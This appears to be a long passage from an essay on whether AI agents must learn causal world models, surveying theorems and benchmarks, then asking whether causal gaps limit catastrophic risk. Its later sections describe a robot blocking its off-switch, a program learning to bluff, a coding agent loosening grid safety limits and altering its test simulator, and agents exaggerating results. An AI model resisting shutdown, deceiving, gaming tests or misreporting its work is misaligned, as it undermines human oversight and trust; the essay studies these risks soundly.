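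Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must learn a causal model even when their actions affect their environment. They also extended the approach to environments with several agents and to sequences of decisions made with incomplete information. Their results remove the most obvious reason to think the original result was irrelevant to agents that act in the world.

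Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), shows how the method works. The observer again starts from the utility and works backward but skips the variables that the decision affects directly. In a small example, a decision affects X, and the observer wants to know whether X affects Y. The payoffs used in the calculation reward the agent when its decision, 0 or 1, matches Y. The observer fixes X at 0 and mixes in cases where Y is certain to be 1. The best decision switches when the original cases make up a share q = 5/7 of the mixture, so the observer calculates that Y is 0 with probability 0.7 in the original cases. With X fixed at 1, that probability is 0.1, so X affects Y.

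This version of the algorithm requires an agent that always makes the best decision. It also does not recover the probabilities for variables that the decision directly affects. In the lawn example, the observer would not learn how reliably the sprinkler wets the grass, although a good controller would need to know that.

### Many goals in one environment

Many agents work in a fairly stable environment but keep receiving new instructions. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what such an agent must know. The environment in the paper has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current one. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities do not change over time, and the agent can eventually reach any state from any other.

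A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, a robot that must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger has a goal of depth 3. The theorem concerns agents whose probability of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is a failure rate relative to that agent.

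The proof again depends on observing when an agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a sticky door opens with probability 0.3 each time a robot pushes it. An observer gives the robot a goal, and the robot's first move commits it to achieving that goal either by opening the door at most r times in 10 pushes or by opening it more than r times. The probability of at most two openings is 0.38 and of at most three is 0.65. A capable robot therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 2 and "at most r" when r is 3. The observer can conclude from this switch that the door opens about three times in ten.

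By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer recovers a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts how the environment will change. Since it predicts the results of the agent's own actions, it contains some causal knowledge. For an agent that does not randomize, the error in each probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With a failure rate of 0.04 and a true probability of 0.5, the bound works out as follows:

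| Goal depth | Maximum error | Possible estimates of a true probability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.14 to 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

An AI that succeeds at goals with five steps may know hardly anything about its environment, but one that succeeds at goals with hundreds of steps must have a fairly accurate model of it. The length of the goals matters more than the failure rate. For goals with 50 steps, raising the failure rate from 0.04 to 0.5 increases the model's maximum error only from 0.10 to 0.14.

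Richens, Abel and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behavior, with longer records producing more capable agents. At every goal depth, even the best agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the formula suggests. This indicates that good average performance can be enough to recover a model in a small environment.

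A second theorem shows that agents that pursue only immediate goals need no such model. To get through one of two doors on the next step, a robot only has to know which door is more likely to open. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.31 and 0.3, so an observer learns almost nothing about either number from that choice. An AI could be the best in the world at one-step tasks and still be unable to predict the results of a long plan.

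### Hidden information and random choices

These results assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions. An agent can sometimes make up for a lack of understanding by acting randomly. Suppose two rooms look identical, and the way out requires turning left in the first and right in the second. A robot with no memory that always turns the same way never gets out, but one that turns at random eventually will.

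Cifuentes proved that an agent that randomizes must still learn something about its environment if its failure rate is below one half. At one half, the agent could flip a coin between the two options every time and reveal nothing. Below one half, the guarantee is weaker than for an agent that does not randomize. With a failure rate of 0.04, a probability of 0.5 and goals of depth 51, the maximum error is about 0.18 for an agent that randomizes and 0.10 for one that does not.

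Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals, with only two alternatives, are enough if the agent does not randomize. The observer could offer the robot a choice between opening the sticky door on a single push and failing to open it several times in a row. The door opens on one push with probability 0.3, stays shut for three pushes with probability 0.343, and stays shut for four with probability 0.240. So a perfect robot chooses three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. From these two choices alone, the observer can conclude that the door opens with a probability between 0.276 and 0.318.

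The extension to hidden information is less impressive than it sounds. The goals refer to the true states, so the result applies even when every state looks the same to the agent, and the agent may achieve a goal without ever knowing it. Because the goals have no deadline, the agent can wander at random after its first choice. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know about the hidden states. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

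Goyal and Yadav prove in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* that an agent that performs optimally on a rich enough set of goals must have a model that predicts its observations. Such a model is a more natural requirement for an agent with limited senses. Their proof relies on the environment being able to restart, which lets an observer test the agent repeatedly from similar histories, but many real situations cannot be restarted.

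In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes that an agent has low average regret over a set of tasks, rather than that it succeeds at every goal. An agent that sees everything must still have an approximate model of the effects of its actions. An agent with incomplete information must also have a memory that functions as beliefs about what it cannot see. This version is easier to apply to real systems because average performance is much closer to what engineers measure.

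### New environments require more causal knowledge than new goals

A world model that is good enough for any goal in one environment can still leave out causal relations. Richens, Abel and colleagues give an example in which the state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X influences Y within a single time step. An agent can plan optimally for any goal if it knows the probabilities of how X and Y will change together after each action. Those probabilities are almost always compatible with Y influencing X as well, so the agent does not need to know which variable influences the other.

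Suppose a farm robot knows exactly how likely each combination of air pressure and barometer needle position is tomorrow, given today's combination and what the robot does today. As long as nobody tampers with the barometer, this is enough for every goal the robot might receive. If someone jams the needle, the robot also needs to know that the pressure moves the needle and not the reverse. Adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Richens, Abel and colleagues suggest that there may be a counterpart of Pearl's ladder for agents, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge.

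An AI that performs well on many different tasks may thus have a good world model but still lack parts of the causal model it would need if its surroundings changed. Testing it on more tasks in the same surroundings would not necessarily reveal the missing parts.

### What an agent can do without a causal model

Lacking a causal model does not limit how well an agent can perform in familiar conditions, but it rules out guaranteed competence across a wide range of changes. Richens and Everitt say that AI systems that control the hot plasma in fusion experiments, and those that predict the shapes of proteins, arguably solve problems without a richer model of the underlying processes. Similarly, the hay controller that misunderstands barometers does exactly as well as a meteorologist could until someone interferes with the needle.

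The theorem about distribution shifts also concerns agents that get no practice after a change. With practice, a controller with the wrong causal model could leave some hay uncovered on days when the needle is jammed, find that most of it stays dry, and change its policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out that where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, an agent will have to learn as it goes, and only as fast as the environment responds. This is a serious handicap when mistakes do serious harm or results take years to appear, but much less of one for software that can try something thousands of times a day.

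The loss from a missing causal model also depends on how often the relevant change occurs. If the needle jams at low on one day in a hundred, the mistaken controller loses an average of 0.00125 a day, about 0.15 percent of what it normally earns. If the needle stays jammed for the whole harvest, the controller loses 0.125 every day.

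## Do current AI systems still lack causal models?

Richens and Everitt's theorem does not establish how much causal knowledge existing AI systems have, which only tests can show. Since 2023, researchers have asked language models questions about causes, looked inside smaller models for representations of their worlds, and had AI agents experiment on broken systems to repair them.

### Causal parrots

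Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accepted that language models sometimes answer causal questions correctly but argued that the models cannot be causal. They explained the correct answers using a "meta structural causal model", whose variables encode causal facts about other causal models. For example, suppose many books state that moving up a mountain lowers the temperature. The statement describes the effect of an intervention, but a system that predicts text can repeat it after learning only that those words tend to occur together. Zečević and colleagues conjectured that whenever a language model succeeds at causal inference, its training text contained such causal facts. Their own tests suggested that the models of the time were weak even at repeating these facts.

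Pearl made much the same point about text in 2023. The conjecture can also be tested, because a parrot should do well on causal relations that people have written about and badly on new ones.

The first results fitted this prediction. Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 identified the direction of causation in 97 percent of a standard set of pairs, such as altitude and temperature. Plenty of text describes how those pairs are related. In Corr2Cause, a test published the same year, models must judge whether a causal conclusion follows from a list of correlations among abstract variables. Most did little better than guessing. Training them on examples raised their scores, but *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) notes that the trained models failed when the variables were relabeled.

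### High scores on a test with shortcuts

CLadder, also from 2023, is the best-known test of formal causal reasoning and covers all three levels of Pearl's ladder. A computer program picks a causal graph, a set of probabilities and a story, and turns them into a yes-or-no question. Since the program can keep producing new questions, a model cannot pass by memorizing old ones.

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested models released over several years on 9,866 newly generated questions. GPT-3.5 answered 55.5 percent correctly, GPT-4 71.0 percent, and GPT-5.5 94.7 percent when it could reason before answering. These scores, taken at face value, would show that language models have learned to reason about causes.

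But a model can answer some types of CLadder questions correctly without causal reasoning. One type gives the probability of an outcome with and without some condition, then asks whether imposing the condition would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer in CLadder, though it would give the wrong one for the barometer. For another type, the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one thing affects another or asks if it has no effect.

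To see how well a system can do using such patterns, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees. They gave it only superficial features of each question, such as its length, a few of its numbers and whether certain words appeared. They also tried the models on CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual reasoning with similar wording.

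| System | CLadder (% correct) | CounterBench (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5 | 52.1 |
| Random forest trained on CLadder | 86.8 | 79.1 |

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely seen CLadder questions in their training data and learned the patterns. As evidence, they report that removing the description of the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions lowered five leading models' scores by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

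These removals are weaker evidence than they appear. Without the graph, a student who understood causation perfectly would probably also compare the two probabilities, and would usually be right. With no numbers at all, the student could still guess from the story. So the removals show that CLadder is a poor test, but they don't show how the models answer the complete questions. GPT-5.2's erratic answers are a better sign of shallow reasoning. The model always answered one question correctly until Clarke and colleagues deleted "hard" from "hard-working", and then it was almost always wrong.

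The shortcuts also don't explain one of the models' best results. Some CLadder questions concern counterfactuals in which fixed rules determine every outcome, as in Pearl's firing squad. The random forest got 48.6 percent of these right, no better than a coin flip, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.0 percent. A large language model might have found subtler patterns that the forest missed, but nobody has identified any.

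CounterBench suggests that current systems do still lack causal models, since every commercial model scored near chance on it. However, the prompt asked for a one-word answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than GPT-3.5, which is odd given that it is much stronger at nearly everything else. Something about the format may have lowered every model's score. Repeating the test with room for written reasoning would help settle this, as would using a private question generator, which is one of the remedies Clarke and colleagues propose.

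### Maps inside small models

A model's answers to questions are indirect evidence of what it has learned. Researchers can get more direct evidence by training a small model on a world they fully understand and examining its internal activity. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li and colleagues trained a model to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. From the model's internal activity, they could read off which squares held which color. When they altered this activity as if one piece had changed color, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which shows that it was using the information it had stored about the board to choose moves.

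A model's map can also be badly wrong even when its predictions are nearly perfect. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always gave valid routes, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by those routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others. When the researchers forced detours at just 1 percent of turns, a model trained on efficient routes reached the destination by a valid route only about two-thirds of the time.

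Models trained on random routes learned more accurate maps. This fits the theory, because a driver who turns at random takes actions that an efficient driver never would, so the records also include the results of wrong turns.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on a model that predicted planetary orbits accurately. They trained it further to predict the gravitational forces on the planets, then looked for a formula that matched its answers. The formula was not Newton's law, and it changed with the sample of solar systems they used. The model had learned to continue orbits without learning the simple law that produces them.

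Like the hay controller, these models performed well without an accurate picture of their worlds. The results are weaker evidence about today's leading systems, which were trained on physics textbooks and street guides as well as lists of positions and turns.

### Finding causes by experiment

CLadder and similar benchmarks give a model all the information it needs to answer each question. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that they measure how accurately the model makes an inference when it has that information. They don't test whether it can find out what affects what, which someone repairing an unfamiliar machine would have to do first.

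An AI system trained only passively can still learn to discover causes by experimenting. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained an agent only to imitate records of an expert who experimented to find out which variables mattered and then used the results. When the agent faced causal relations that had not appeared in the records, it ran its own experiments and used what it found. A language model might similarly learn how to find causes from the experiments described in scientific papers.

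*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current language models can do the same on a larger scale. An agent receives a report on a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data center, whose output has fallen. The agent has about 25 controls and 15 experiments to find a repair. In each experiment, it either records 400 units as they are or changes some controls on a fresh batch of 400. A hidden causal model determines the results. A repair counts as working if it achieves at least 90 percent of the improvement from the best known repair.

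The names and units are realistic, but Chen and colleagues assigned each control's causal role at random, so recalling how real greenhouses work helps little and a causal parrot should fail. Each simulated world also contains a trap for anyone who picks a repair from correlations alone.

| What makes the repair difficult | GPT-6 Astra (% repaired) | Claude Opus 5.5 (% repaired) |
|---|---|---|
| The correlation suggests moving a control the wrong way | 56 | 38 |
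| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 83 | 65 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61 | 3 |
| Two separate causes each reduce output | 6 | 2 |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6 | 0 |

The first row is the most informative because trusting the correlation in those worlds would make things worse. GPT-6 Astra still found a working repair in more than half of its attempts. It had only 18 attempts at these worlds, but Opus had 60 and repaired 38 percent. Choosing controls and doses at random worked in only 13 percent of worlds overall.

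The agents were still far from expert. Astra repaired 53 percent of all worlds, while a short script that ranked controls by their correlation with output and then tested them repaired 51 percent. The script has no general understanding of causes and succeeds because it tests controls before recommending one. A good score therefore shows that an agent can use experiments, but not that it has a sophisticated causal model.

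Answering a causal question was also much easier for agents than working out which question to ask. In a companion test, Chen and colleagues told agents which effect or decision to investigate and let them collect data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its best setup, scored 90 percent on the main set of these questions. In the repair test, it found a repair and correctly explained the cause in less than 4 percent of worlds.

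Some of the failures had little to do with understanding causation. Agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues let them see the entire history, the share of worlds that Astra both repaired and explained rose from 41 to 56 percent. Doubling the number of experiments helped Opus. Even an engineer who understood causation well might do badly after losing half of the lab notebook.

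### Choosing experiments in AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used real machine-learning problems instead of artificial settings like simulated greenhouses. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. This separated the choice of experiments from programming skill. Changing a training method and measuring the effect is an intervention in Pearl's sense.

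Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each of eight tasks, and compared the AI with the best expert attempt on each task. If the AI needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40, it would be twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1, a much earlier model, was 0.07 times as efficient.

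They also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the results of earlier ones. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation in training made an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' average error was about halfway between these two figures. In this field, LeCun's claim that agents built on language models cannot predict the effects of their actions is no longer accurate. But the models were trained on a great deal of text about machine learning, so part of their success could still come from repeating that text.

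The models had weaknesses that matter for causal inference. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas humans typically made one change at a time. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

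None of the 540 classified AI submissions introduced a new technique, and neither did any of the human ones, so even experts managed these tasks by adapting known methods.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a harder test. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars, and both exaggerated their success in their write-ups. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had originally worked on those questions rejected the results.

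These failures limit what one can conclude from TasteVal, where the AI always had a defined problem and usually a reliable score to improve. They are weaker evidence about whether AI systems lack causal models, because a researcher could correctly predict the effect of every proposed change and still fail to invent the right method.

### Ordering tests is different from intervening

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presented a system that diagnoses simulated patients step by step, asking questions and ordering tests until it decides it has enough evidence. The system was right in 83 percent of very difficult cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes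 that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the results depend heavily on which language model the system uses, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

This is impressive medicine but only indirect evidence about causal models. A blood test, like a second barometer reading, provides information without changing what it measures. Diagnosis requires the probability of each disease given the findings so far, which belongs to the lowest level of Pearl's ladder, so a very good associational system could do well. Choosing a treatment would be a better test, because records of past treatments may be confounded.

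### Gaps that are hard to find

A model can have a high average score and still make isolated mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four that require the same ability. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. But on average, they answered all four questions correctly in each of four tries for only 86 percent of the groups.

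Some drop in accuracy is inevitable when all 16 answers must be right. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time, so if its mistakes were spread at random, it would get all 16 right in about 70 percent of groups (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4 percent because nearly all its mistakes were on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. A wrong answer was also a poor predictor of whether a model would fail other versions of the question. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of 18 models failed the same version, but nearly all of their other answers were right.

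People are inconsistent too. On the original question in each group, individuals were right 91 percent of the time, even after Kelly and colleagues removed questions that fewer than three in four people solved. But an engineer usually has some idea which questions a colleague will find hard. In this study, the number of people who solved a question did not predict how well the models would do on it.

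Only two of the exam's 136 groups test causal and counterfactual reasoning, and 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading images. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, a model gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after someone had changed a crucial detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors are the most relevant to Pearl's criticism because they are the kind he expected from a system with no causal model of its own.

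### Which of the four claims still hold

Ordinary neural networks still contain no explicit causal graph. This matters less now that they work as agents, because an agent can write one down or run a program that searches for causes in data. But the agent may get the graph wrong. Chen and colleagues asked their agents to explain each repair by identifying the hidden cause's marker, the misleading correlations and the direction in which each control worked. Only 55 percent of working repairs came with a correct explanation.

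Current AI systems have some causal knowledge. Even memorized facts about altitude and temperature would count, and the agents that moved a control in the opposite direction from the one the correlation suggested had discovered something they could not have read anywhere. A defender of the causal parrots argument could reply that the agents were following an experimental method they had read about. That may be true, but human scientists also learn to experiment from other people.

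The evidence best fits the claim that AI systems have causal knowledge of some situations but not others. The leading models can find a single hidden cause quite often but almost never two separate ones, and they do much better when someone else has posed the question. Researchers could map the gaps by combining two existing tests, putting the same causal structure into many different stories with the variables' roles shuffled and giving credit only to models that solve every version. This would make it easy to check Pearl's prediction about the firing squad and inoculation. If the newest models passed consistently, including on structures with several causes, it would be hard to defend the claim that their causal knowledge is patchy.

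Hardly any of this work addresses the last claim, that an AI has no model of what its own reward depends on. The closest evidence comes from ACED worlds in which one control changes the reported output but not the true output. GPT-6 Astra repaired 78 percent of these and Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 72 percent, so both can often tell a real improvement from one that is only reported. But someone had described the task to them, so their success does not show which features of the world their training taught them to pursue. To find out, researchers would have to train a system in conditions where two things always accompany the reward but only one causes it, then change each separately and see which one the system pursues.

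## Would an AI without a causal model be unable to cause a catastrophe?

Current AI systems have gaps in their causal knowledge. These gaps are reassuring only if they would stop an AI from causing a catastrophe, not just from doing some jobs well. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A financial crash, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster need not be any of these, because people live in many places and can adapt. An existential catastrophe in this sense is much harder to cause than a serious accident.

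### Why a catastrophe seems to require a causal model

An AI that tried to take control from people would probably have to deceive them, gather resources and keep them from switching it off. These steps are useful only for what they lead to, so an AI that doesn't represent the effects of its actions would seem to have no reason to take them.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea precise by defining what it means for an agent to intend an outcome. In one example, a robot is fetching coffee, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The robot blocks the switch, which raises its chance of success from 80 to 100 percent. If the robot were guaranteed to stay on either way, blocking the switch would be no better than leaving it alone. Staying on was therefore the robot's reason for blocking the switch, so under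 the definition, the robot intended to stay on.

The same test excludes side effects from the outcomes a person intends. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money may also destroy a neighbor's car. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

This definition refers to the agent's own beliefs. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own causal model. An agent with no causal model therefore cannot intend anything.

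An AI without a causal model also cannot deceive anyone, under the definition that *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) takes from earlier work. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. In the paper's example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and can defend its position or retreat. Its enemy sees the choice but not the army's strength, and wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 if the enemy does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. A weak army that retreats is attacked and gets 1. If it defends, the enemy believes it is strong and does not attack, so it gets 2. If the enemy were certain not to attack anyway, the weak army would retreat and get 3, so it defends in order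 to influence the enemy's decision.

Richens and Everitt's theorem about distribution shifts is another reason for reassurance. An agent without an accurate causal model must do badly after some change in its environment, and people who want to stop it can choose the change. Anyone who discovers that the farm's hay controller relies on the barometer can defeat it by moving the needle. An AI trying to take over the world would face many people looking for such a weakness, in a situation unlike anything in its training. This is probably the best argument for the reassuring reading, but it holds only if people notice the attempt and find the weakness in time.

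### Deception that training can produce

The definitions don't rule out an AI that behaves deceptively without understanding why the deception works. Sahbane and colleagues trained a program to play the army's side with a very simple form of reinforcement learning. It played games under random conditions, learned which policies earned the most, and, without any safeguard, learned to bluff. It did not need a model of the enemy's beliefs, because training favored bluffing for its higher reward. The game was tiny and the enemy's strategy never changed, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily such behavior arises elsewhere. But it shows that the causal knowledge needed to classify a policy as deceptive can be in the researchers' description of the game and not in the program. On the strict definition, a program with no causal model would not be deceiving anyone, even though its bluff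 would still make the enemy hold off.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral definition that doesn't require looking inside the agent. An outcome counts as intended if the agent would change its behavior were that outcome already guaranteed. They asked GPT-4 whether a person with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin, and it told the person to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the person an ambulance. The two definitions agree for an agent that always adapts perfectly, but may not for one that doesn't. The behavioral test can also give odd results when applied naively, because a model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

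An incentive is different again. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, ask what the best possible policy would try to control. In their notation, U is the agent's utility and U with the subscript X_d is the utility it would get if some decision d affected only the variable X, with everything else unchanged. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent can observe,

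E[U_(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

In the coffee robot example, X is whether the robot stays on. The robot's best policy is to block the switch, which gives an expected utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have with the switch left alone, expected utility would be 0.8. These expected utilities differ, so the incentive exists.

Everitt and colleagues proved that such an incentive requires a chain of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. If there is such a chain, some set of numbers will produce the incentive. For example, a program that recommends posts can influence users' opinions, which influence their clicks, so rewarding it for clicks can give it an incentive to manipulate opinions. They suggest breaking the chain by instead rewarding the program for clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences.

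A program's incentive to manipulate depends on its environment and reward, not on whether it has a causal model. A program without one may never learn to manipulate, or it may do so by chance during training, and the resulting reward may reinforce the behavior.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains how a system can behave purposefully without understanding its purpose. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep turning the cooler on in cold rooms, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but its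 training process is.

An AI without a causal model can still repeat deceptive or shutdown-resisting behavior that worked in training. But it is much less likely to invent such behavior for a new situation, or to adapt when people respond in a new way. This limits its ability to take over, though less than being unable to deceive at all would.

### How much information a safe goal requires

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the danger comes from extraordinary competence, and that an AI that behaves simply or randomly is safe. This also supports, for a different reason, the view that an AI without a causal model would be unable to cause a catastrophe.

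In the model, a true reward r* scores every outcome as the AI's designer would. The designer cannot write down all of r*, so the AI maximizes a proxy reward r̂, which contains only some of the information in r*. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the AI achieved it. The AI knows the true environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare this AI with two others. The first knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. It is useless but harmless, like a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would fall over. The second knows the environment perfectly but maximizes an arbitrary reward, and might rearrange the world into something people would find horrible. The researchers set a safety threshold V between the average true rewards of these two AIs and call any performance below it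 catastrophic.

Their main theorem gives the minimum information about r* that r̂ must contain for the AI to reach the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))].

The baseline b is the average true reward from maximizing the best arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome.

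Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. The expression in brackets is

0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits,

so the proxy must contain at least about 2.3 million bits of information about the true reward.

To see where the million comes from, consider a simple case in which all possible outcomes fall at random into a million groups. Only one group will turn out to be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The AI will choose the attainable outcome that scores highest on the proxy, so the proxy needs a good outcome at the top of about half the groups. If only 1 percent of outcomes are good, raising the chance of a good top outcome from 1 to 50 percent takes at least 2.33 bits per group.

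2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many phone photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be far larger. They suggest that specifying a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the requirement depends almost entirely on how rare safe outcomes are and how attainable each one is, and nobody has measured either.

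The number of bits required also depends on whether the AI can generalize. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a second blackout an hour later. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with the same reward. The requirement is just as large if the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. But suppose a cluster contains a million outcomes, each attainable with an independent probability of one in a million. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63 percent, so the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to less than 4. The real requirement is probably somewhere in between.

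The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI could do better by continuing to learn what people want, for example by asking about outcomes it is unsure of.

### Why limited optimization can be best

A second theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, concerns an AI that tries less hard to maximize the proxy. They penalize the AI for straying far from the best policies available to an ignorant agent, and a number λ sets how strongly the AI pursues the proxy despite this penalty. They prove that, however little information the designer can convey, some choice of proxy and λ does better on average than ignorance, as long as the ignorant policies are not always equally good in practice.

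Suppose an AI can choose among 1,000 plans. Of these, 899 have a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 0.5. Another 100 are improvements, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 0.9. The last one exploits a loophole, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true value of 0. Under the penalty, the AI chooses each plan with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy reward).

| Optimization pressure λ | Chance of choosing the loophole | Average true value |
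|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.68 |
| 6 | 80% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.004 |

Moderate pressure does better than both extremes. But at λ = 3, which has the best average in the table, the AI exploits the loophole about one time in eight. If exploiting the loophole caused an irreversible disaster, a good average would do little to make up for it. The theorem also doesn't specify which value of λ the designer should use.

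A low λ makes an AI optimize weakly, while a missing causal model gives it a false belief about the world. A missing causal model therefore may not keep an AI in the safe and useful part of the table the way a low λ would.

### A capable agent with a wrong model

The main theorem compares an agent that knows nothing with one that knows the true environment. It does not cover a capable agent whose model of the environment is wrong. Such an agent may write working software and persuade people to install it, but be wrong about what happens next. Its value could be close to the ignorant agent's, close to the fully informed agent's, or worse than either.

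Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

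Marklund and colleagues present this as a danger of superintelligence, but the agent only has to know that the limits trigger shutdowns and that the simulator determines the test results, not why engineers set the limits where they did. An agent that foresaw the blackout might even leave the limits alone, since a blackout is also an outage, but an agent that didn't foresee it would change them.

Whether ignorant agents are harmless also depends on what they can control. Marklund and colleagues say that a coding agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, which is reasonable if people review its changes. But if the agent could operate the power grid's switches directly, even random actions might be dangerous.

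### Routes to large-scale harm

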